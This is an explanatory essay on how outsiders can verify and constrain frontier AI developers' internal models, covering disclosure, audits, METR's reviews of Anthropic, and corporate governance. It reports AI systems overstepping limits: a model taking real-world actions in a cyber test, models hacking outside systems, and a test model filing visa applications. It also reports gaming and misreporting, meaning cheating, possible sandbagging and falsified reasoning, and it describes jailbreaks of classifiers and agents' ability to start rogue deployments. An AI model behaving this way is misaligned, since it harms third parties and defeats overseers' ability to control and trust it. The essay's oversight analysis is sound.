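Charnock and colleagues recognise that companies won't welcome all 15, and pick four that offer large benefits at little risk: the behaviour the company watches for and its planned response, the gap between internal and public capabilities, the safeguards in place, and the share of pipeline changes that experts review. They would have companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. The provision for earlier reports is important because models are improving quickly. If Anthropic's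 models improve by 29 index points a year, as dprkay estimated, they gain about seven points in 90 days, which is more than the average gap between its internal and public models in 2026.

### Answers for Anthropic's Model 2

Model 2, which Anthropic disclosed in August, is a good test of these questions. The company uses it internally and has no plans to release it, so no law requires a system card for it. The answers below come from Axios's account of the disclosure, METR's chart of Anthropic's models, Charnock and colleagues, and the text of SB 53. "Open" means that there is no answer in any of these sources, though there may be some in Anthropic's risk report.

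| Question | Public answer for Model 2 |
|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | |
| How is it related to public models? | Partly: Anthropic says it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never means to sell |
| How does it score on tests of AI research skill? | Open: METR's chart gives only a combined score, less than two points above the best public model |
| What share of internal computing runs such models? | Open |
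| Where is it ahead of public models? | Partly: noticeably better on many internal tasks, but a smaller step than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos |
| **Usage** | |
| What tasks does it do? | Coding, agentic work and generating data |
| How long does it work without human direction? | Open |
| What share of pipeline changes does an expert review, and how? | Open |
| **Safety mitigations** | |
| What safeguards apply? | Partly: Anthropic monitors its internal agents, but which checks cover Model 2 is open |
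| Has anyone tried to defeat them? | Partly: a METR researcher tested some of the company's monitoring earlier in the year |
| How does it score on tests of misalignment? | Open |
| **Governance** | |
| Which uses are forbidden? | Open |
| What rules and reporting channels do staff have? | Partly: state law requires an anonymous channel |
| What behaviour does the company watch for, and how would it respond? | Open |
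| How often does it review its practices? | Partly: the law requires a yearly review of its framework |
| Who has access? | Partly: Anthropic staff, number open |

Only one question is fully answered. Seven are partly answered, sometimes with facts about the company rather than the model, and seven are unanswered. Of the four priority questions, two are partly answered and two, including the one about expert review, are unanswered. The missing answers concern work through which a flaw could spread, because data that Model 2 generates may be used to train its successors.

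Anthropic was more forthcoming about Mythos Preview, which it meant to share with partners. Charnock and colleagues cite its statements that staff used the model widely in the later stages of development and reported an average fourfold gain in productivity, and that the company set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before wide internal use. Outsiders can debate whether a day is long enough only because Anthropic published the figure.

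### Risk assessments before training

In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that measures such as transparency laws "are not enough" but had felt like all that was possible. That month, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test for a fixed set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, publish their findings, and answer to an agency with the authority to act. Anthropic had long supported mandatory risk assessments for models on sale, and in November Amodei said he also wanted one at the start of each frontier training run or internal deployment.

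For internal deployment, Amodei's rule would be a big improvement on a summary every three months. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it, and on a quarterly schedule California could have received its summary even later than that. Amodei's rule would have required Anthropic to write its assessment before staff began using the model.

The start of internal deployment is harder to define. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before it was finished, so an assessment on the first day of use would have described a model that was still changing. A rule would have to require updated assessments during training, or limit how many people could use an unfinished model before the company assessed it.

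An assessment at the start of training has a more basic problem, because there is no model to test yet. The company can report how much computing it plans to use, how it will protect the weights, what work it intends to give the model and what results would make it stop. It can also forecast the model's perplexity with some confidence. But even Pachocki does not know which abilities a lower perplexity will bring, so forecasts of specific dangers would be rough. The assessment would be most useful for letting outsiders compare what the company planned before it spent the money with what it did once it had a model to sell.

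### The costs of disclosure and where the remedies fail

Answering such questions has drawbacks, but Charnock and colleagues think companies can limit most of them by publishing only summaries, delaying the disclosure of sensitive facts, and giving the details confidentially to regulators or trusted evaluators.

Delaying disclosure is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets. Competitors can learn about a product from news of its training run long before it goes on sale, but that information loses most of its value once the product is out. Delayed disclosure is much less useful for warning people. In 2026 Anthropic's public models were on average about two months behind its internal ones, so by the time a report came out three months late, customers could often already use a model as capable as the one it described.

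Figures on computing are always awkward to publish. A company could hide how much computing it has for research by reporting only that the share used for internal models had risen by a quarter since the last report. But the rise itself could alarm competitors and make them speed up, and a summary that left it out wouldn't be useful. Charnock and colleagues would keep such figures confidential when publishing them might worsen the race. That seems right, even though a rule like a cap on research computing depends on these figures.

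Attackers gain little from learning how a company shapes a model's character, and much more from knowing exactly how its monitors work. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish how the company shapes the model's character, but share details of the monitors only with people who can help improve them. For example, British and American government testers with access to unreleased versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's classifiers found several ways round them, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the results to strengthen the classifiers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposes a similar split for security, with a general description in public and details for an agency on request. But an agency can request only what it knows to ask about, so a fixed list of questions would work better.

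A misaligned model could also learn from published descriptions of safeguards, because a detailed account of this year's monitoring could end up in the training data of next year's models. Delaying publication helps only if the company has replaced the monitoring by then, and filtering the accounts out of the training data works only if every developer does it thoroughly.

A summary is inadequate if it leaves out the number that matters. Suppose a company makes 2,000 changes to its training pipeline in a week and reports that experts review "most" of them. That would be true if experts reviewed 95% and left 100 changes unreviewed, or if they reviewed 60% and left 800. Companies have little excuse for keeping the percentage secret, because competitors could learn almost nothing from it about how to train a better model.

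None of the remedies deals well with embarrassment. A company that tests its own monitors may have to report that they are weak, which gives it a reason not to test them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining themselves closely, and that confidential reports protect a company from bad press but not from the regulator's reaction. Making the tests compulsory would help, because companies could no longer avoid bad results by not testing. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate how much staff time disclosure would take, but they expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and what they do.

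A drawback of confidential reporting is that the public can't see whether it happens. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from California's public records law, and only officials who specifically need the summaries may read them. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on incidents, with anonymous and aggregated information. There are so few large developers that hiding their identities may mean leaving out most of the detail. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

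New York could fix part of this without revealing any secrets by publishing a list of the reports filed, with the company, filing date and period covered for each. The state will publish the names of large developers that have registered, but the amended act does not require a list of their quarterly summaries. Such a list would let anyone see that a company had missed a quarter and ask why.

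## How outsiders can check what developers report

A list of filings would show whether a company had sent New York its quarterly summary, but not whether the summary was true. To check that, outsiders need evidence chosen by someone other than the company. Developers vary widely in how much they let outsiders see. Some evaluators get little more access than customers, while others work in the company's offices on its equipment.

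### Tests of a finished model

METR tested GPT-5 before OpenAI launched it in August 2025. A poor result on a dangerous task could have meant that the model lacked the ability or was hiding it, so METR had another AI system review the reasoning GPT-5 wrote as it worked. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says this helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose and also uncovered many cases of cheating. METR also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. The test therefore relied partly on OpenAI's word. It also relied on written reasoning, which Mills's sources say the most advanced models now sometimes hide or falsify.

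Governments run similar tests before release. In 2025 the British and American AI institutes had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web for its user. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that the British institute found seven universal attacks and that OpenAI patched them all. The patches made the product safer, but the testing did not show that no other attacks remained. The US government later asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners at first, to leave time for such assessments. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77*, the public got the model on 9 July, about two weeks after OpenAI announced that it was working with the government. Two weeks is long enough to run a prepared set of hacking tests, but short for learning how a model behaves on long tasks.

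Government testers can also publish what they find. In one exercise, the UK AI Security Institute had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, as it normally did then, and the model was running without Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The institute published a report on the incident in August, even though the incident reflected badly on its own procedures as well as on the model.

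Clean results are much weaker evidence. If a model misbehaves on a share *p* of tasks, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If all 43 British runs had gone well, the institute could have ruled out only misbehaviour rates above about 7%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, and a company whose agents work around the clock would still see misbehaviour regularly at that rate. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Testing a model also cannot show what the company's staff have been using it for.

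### Reviews of a company's own report

An evaluator can also examine the argument a company makes from its own evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR (2026) thought the report failed to support this conclusion, but agreed with it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. Anthropic's argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

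Such a review is good at catching weak reasoning. A reviewer who sees the private version can also judge whether the public one is fair. In March, METR reviewed another Anthropic report using an unredacted copy. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers both the redactions and the argument.

It is much harder for a reviewer to find what a company left out or does not know than to check what it reported. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that its classifiers for chemical and biological dangers had an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier. Someone reading the company's earlier reports could hardly have found it either. Deliberate deception would be even harder to catch, and METR acknowledged in 2025 that its review practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

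### Audits and levels of assurance

An auditor decides what evidence to ask for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a rigorous check by a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and compares its systems and practices with relevant standards. The audit covers the whole company, because a model used only inside the company can still do harm. An auditor might look at how the company divides its computing power, read records of its decisions and interview its staff.

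Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and assess the company as a whole. Audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet possible. Only an AAL-4 audit could rule out significant deception by the company, so audits today offer limited protection against a developer determined to lie.

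They also want audit findings to expire. An auditor would state the conditions under which a conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions changed. This is a sensible rule for products that companies update constantly, but it means that auditors can never finish the job, and there are not many of them. (Several of the paper's more than 40 contributors work for organisations that could expect more work and influence under such a system, including METR and Apollo Research.)

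In early 2026, METR tried something close to a company-wide audit with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR examined whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly resistant to security measures. It expected this ability to grow substantially within months. Tests of public models alone could not have answered the question, because the answer depends on the permissions companies give their agents and how closely they monitor them.

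### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators stay at a company after an auditor would have left. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside team ongoing access to check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early discussions with several more, including Hugging Face. The White House accord also commits its signatories to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

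These evaluators are best placed to check promises about conduct. For example, whether Anthropic keeps its 14-day wait depends on what its researchers do with a new model during that time. Testing the finished model probably wouldn't reveal a breach, and an auditor who arrived months later would have to rely on logs. An evaluator in the building can ask the researchers that day. But six people cannot watch several thousand employees and all their agents, so they will mostly find problems where they choose to look.

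Shorter visits can also help. An outside review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, listed in METR's *Updates* for October, found several previously unknown weaknesses.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with internal data on training compute, headcount, staff surveys and AI use.

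*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and wasn't given the chance, so in that respect it saw less than it had in the spring. But it learned much more about how Anthropic worked, and the study seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

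The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 came from different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, and Brinsa reports that METR found most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean that part of the acceleration was not real, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

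Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they said 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They drew on both internal evidence and the benchmarks.

The interviews help explain the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It believed that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025 and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026.

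In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it could be true without contradicting the other figure. If AI made 55% of the work of building a model 12 times faster but did not speed up the rest, such as training runs that take weeks, the whole job would take about half as long as before (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50).

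METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further over the next year, as Lorica notes.

### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can check little of this for themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

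METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely. It could also say where Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended significantly on it, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than cutting passages silently, because readers know which conclusions they are taking on trust. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis matters more than last year's benchmark scores for judging how soon recursive self-improvement might run away.

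Anthropic has a good reason for the redactions. It says it wants the industry to slow down, and a detailed account of what speeds up research would help every competitor. But METR wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Other experts might interpret it differently, but they cannot see it. Anthropic could reduce this problem without telling its competitors anything by showing the same evidence to a second evaluator. Brundage and colleagues also propose giving full audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators.

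### The August risk report and METR's reviews

While working at Anthropic, METR could compare the company's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research. In the public risk report, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. Brinsa describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

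The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate of 1.97, which is less than two. But it understated the acceleration, because readers would naturally have taken it to mean that Anthropic was safely below two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, a criticism that required information missing from the public version.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before because its models had become too capable for its best tests. METR accepted that rating but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote more firmly, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, that the models appeared to have crossed it.

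On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. Under its policy, the threshold applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It could therefore accept that the threshold applied without admitting that it had misjudged its July models.

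METR also reviewed the part of the report about misalignment, where Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the new rating was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

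A rating that depends on a model having limited capabilities can go out of date quickly. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review on 20 October, 14 weeks after the date the risk report covered. By then Anthropic's staff had Model 4, two models after the one the company had disclosed in August.

### Who chooses, who pays and who may publish

Anthropic chose METR for all this work and could end the arrangement. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are reasonable, but Anthropic decides who meets them. Accenture, for example, is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a partnership to bring Claude to its own clients, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

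In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job. The social ties are hard to avoid while so few people know how to assess a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction, which would at least make it harder for auditors to use an audit to seek a job with the developer.

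METR depends on developers for access rather than fees. It took no money from Anthropic for the assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data, and in August it reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. But its need for access affects what it writes. METR says that in its spring pilot it objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly important, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor especially relevant.

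The publication terms have changed several times in 2026. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that, under the latest terms, Anthropic cannot veto what the embedded team publishes. However, EconoTimes notes that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | Could a company block publication? | Redactions |
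|---|---|---|---|
| Spring pilot with four companies | Best internal models and non-public information | No, but it could withdraw without the public knowing | Some, which METR mentioned only if it thought them highly relevant |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Yes | None |
| Assessment of research speed, November | Internal data and staff, but no use of unreleased models | METR could freely publish its main conclusions | Most of the key evidence |
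| Embedded team, since October | Nearly what an employee sees | No | Anthropic can require some |

Companies could withdraw from the pilot silently, which was a serious weakness. If a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked the findings, readers would have seen a report on four companies and never known about the fifth. METR would like later assessments to have clearer standards for what it must see and what the public must learn.

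Anthropic could have suppressed the misalignment review, but it let METR publish it in full. The published study of research speed omits most of its best evidence, even though METR had a firmer right to publish its conclusions. This is probably because reading one report exposed METR to fewer secrets than eleven weeks of internal data did. If so, embedded evaluators will learn more than any earlier evaluators, but readers will have to take more of their findings on trust as long as the company decides what is too sensitive to publish.

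Companies have reason to worry about leaks. METR reported two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could go to the company's premises to read the most sensitive material, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

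They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created to supervise accounting firms after Enron's collapse. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. If it could also rule on redactions, neither the developer nor the evaluator would make the final decision about what the public sees. No such body exists for AI. As a quicker remedy, the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress could subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment, and Mowshowitz supports the idea.

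## Who can stop or reverse a decision to train, use or release a model

An embedded evaluator who concludes that a model is dangerous can warn the company and, within limits, the public, but cannot make the company stop. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra helps show who could. In August 2026, OpenAI held Astra back because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in the company's safety policy, but Astra was on general release by 5 September.

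### Executives and internal committees

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, its Safety Advisory Group could recommend against a release, but Altman or someone he appointed made the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee could review such decisions and demand information about them, and the board could reverse them. No federal law requires OpenAI to follow any of these steps.

Internal warnings help only if executives act on them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Companies may also bypass the committees meant to approve their decisions. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of Bing containing the unreleased GPT-4 on users in India without the required approval from a safety board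 that Microsoft and OpenAI shared. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it in June 2024.

Executives most often make the decision to halt, delay or restrict a model. They ordered OpenAI's two halts to training, Anthropic's delay to pretraining and the restriction of Mythos Preview. The clearest exception in 2026 was the US government's order in June to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### The board that removed Sam Altman

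Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, puts a corporation's board in charge of its business. Directors can therefore forbid a release, a training run or an internal use, and can replace a chief executive who ignores them. On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors replaced its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a profit-making company, so its board did not answer to investors.

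The directors' vote was legally sufficient to remove Altman, but his removal lasted only five days. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and had no seat on the board, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also had money at stake, because a planned sale of staff shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

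A law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that trust between OpenAI's directors and Sam Altman had broken down, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused his removal. The directors were not trying to stop a release, but they lacked information they would have needed to stop one. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

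Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita's view that OpenAI's board might have had too little "cognitive distance" from the people it supervised, because so many of its members were AI experts. He had the same worry about the business people who replaced them. Directors with different backgrounds might well have asked better questions, but they would not have stopped Microsoft from making its offer. The board's more obvious mistake was to give staff almost no explanation. If it had published evidence that a particular model was dangerous, some of those 700 employees might have taken its side. In 2026, when many employees share such fears, a board might find more support.

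### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public mission as well as profit. The foundation took about 26% of the shares, along with special shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors. Because the nonprofit's assets are charitable, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the restructuring in court. They used that power to obtain written commitments from OpenAI before letting it proceed.

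Under those agreements, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if the company's own standards would allow it. The committee could have blocked Astra's release if it had found the case for releasing the model unconvincing. Its power over internal use is less clear. It oversees development and can require safeguards there too, but halting a release is the strongest measure named in the agreements.

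*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier) separates five choices: a board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind, and its resources. OpenAI's safety committee does well on legal structure and binding power but is weaker on membership. When the restructuring took effect, the foundation had eight directors, and seven of them, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The eighth was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI had a year to find at least one more director who sat only on the foundation's board. Even with two such directors, if the foundation dismissed the company's board, most of the people it removed would be its own directors.

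The foundation also has a lot of money at stake. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking funds in September at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. If the foundation still held 26%, its shares would be worth about $364 billion, and a delay that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost it about $36 billion. The mission-only rule is meant to keep such sums out of safety decisions, but outsiders can't see whether it does. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to wait until safeguards were ready, but he would not say whether it had ever done so.

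### Anthropic's trust and its stock market listing

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may balance shareholders' profits against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The company has added a trust to this structure. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whom the company tries to insulate from any financial interest in it. They hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect and remove some of the directors. That number has grown over time, and the trustees now choose most of the board.

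The trust cannot order Anthropic to withhold a model. It would have to persuade the directors to do so, or replace enough of them, and the new board would then have to overrule the chief executive. The company could release the model before the trustees finished this process. Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy required executives to send their decision and the evidence for it to the board and the trustees before releasing a model that needed stronger safeguards. This gave the trustees time to object but no veto. The trust has appointed several directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. There is no publicly known case of the trust removing a director or preventing a release.

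Anthropic's listing in November 2026 left the trust in place and also gave the founders strong voting power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy. Another consists of a single share. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, enough to win even if every other shareholder opposed them.

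In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The latest appointments give this view some support. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee, the trust's chair praised his background in "law, governance, and international affairs" in Anthropic's announcement. But the company also lists AI safety among the trustees' fields, and a lawyer may be better than an engineer at challenging a chief executive.

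If Mowshowitz is right about the votes, the trust is weakest when the founders and staff agree that a model is safe and only the trustees disagree, which is when a company most needs an independent body. The trust would be much stronger with employees on its side, so they could decide a serious dispute, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

The founders' votes protect them from impatient investors, who could not vote them out even if they withheld a profitable model for a year. The company also has the money to wait. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. But its filing revealed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that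 Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Executives who believe that will find it hard not to use a new model for research.

### What shareholders can do in court

Shareholders who cannot outvote the founders can still sue, and the listing made this much easier. In Delaware, shareholders need at least 2% of a public benefit corporation's stock to sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the mission. If the company is listed, they need only 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. At the $2 trillion valuation that Basu says Anthropic's leaked prospectus envisaged, 2% would be $40 billion. At the 20 November closing price of $88.91 given by Zinner, $2 million buys about 22,500 shares. A small fund that cares about safety could now afford to bring a case.

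Winning would be much harder, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. A claim that directors ignored a danger altogether may be more likely to succeed. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court let shareholders proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly outbreak of listeria, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The directors of an AI company might face a similar case if they never asked about its internal models.

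Investors can also sue over false statements, including any in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The risk of a lawsuit gives the company a new reason to describe its safety practices accurately, but it may also encourage vaguer language, as California's rule on safety frameworks does.

### Protection for staff who report dangers

Employees often learn of a danger before the board does. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some of those who report one. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, and inform directors every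 quarter. An employee who sues successfully can recover legal fees.

This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a dangerous result while working on the company's chips may not qualify. The protection also doesn't cover someone who goes to a journalist. Older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations to the authorities, but a company can do something very dangerous with an AI model without breaking a law.

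The listing added another protection at Anthropic. Federal law forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected securities fraud, whatever their job, so it would protect a safety researcher who reported a suspicion that the company had misled investors about a model. In the European Union, whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI employees throughout the United States, but Congress has not passed it.

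None of these laws lets an employee stop a developer from training, using or releasing a model. They help employees warn someone who can, but that person may decide to do nothing. The old non-disparagement agreements kept many warnings from reaching such a person.

### The White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September promised to add checks of their own, which Mascellino describes as four layers. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and should keep it from hacking into systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

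The layers apply during training as well as deployment, so the accord covers models that the public cannot use. However, Mascellino does not describe any power for the internal team or the auditor to stop a release. A board committee might already have that power, as OpenAI's does, but the accord appears to leave this to each company. A committee that finds a serious problem is supposed to make sure it is fixed, but it is unclear whether the model stays in use in the meantime.

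Enforcement is the largest gap. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the government's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks reacted to the signing by saying the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord does allow that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

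The government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, and the warning carried no penalty. One of the leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

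In early December the companies accepted dates for the first time. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
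| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent committee of directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

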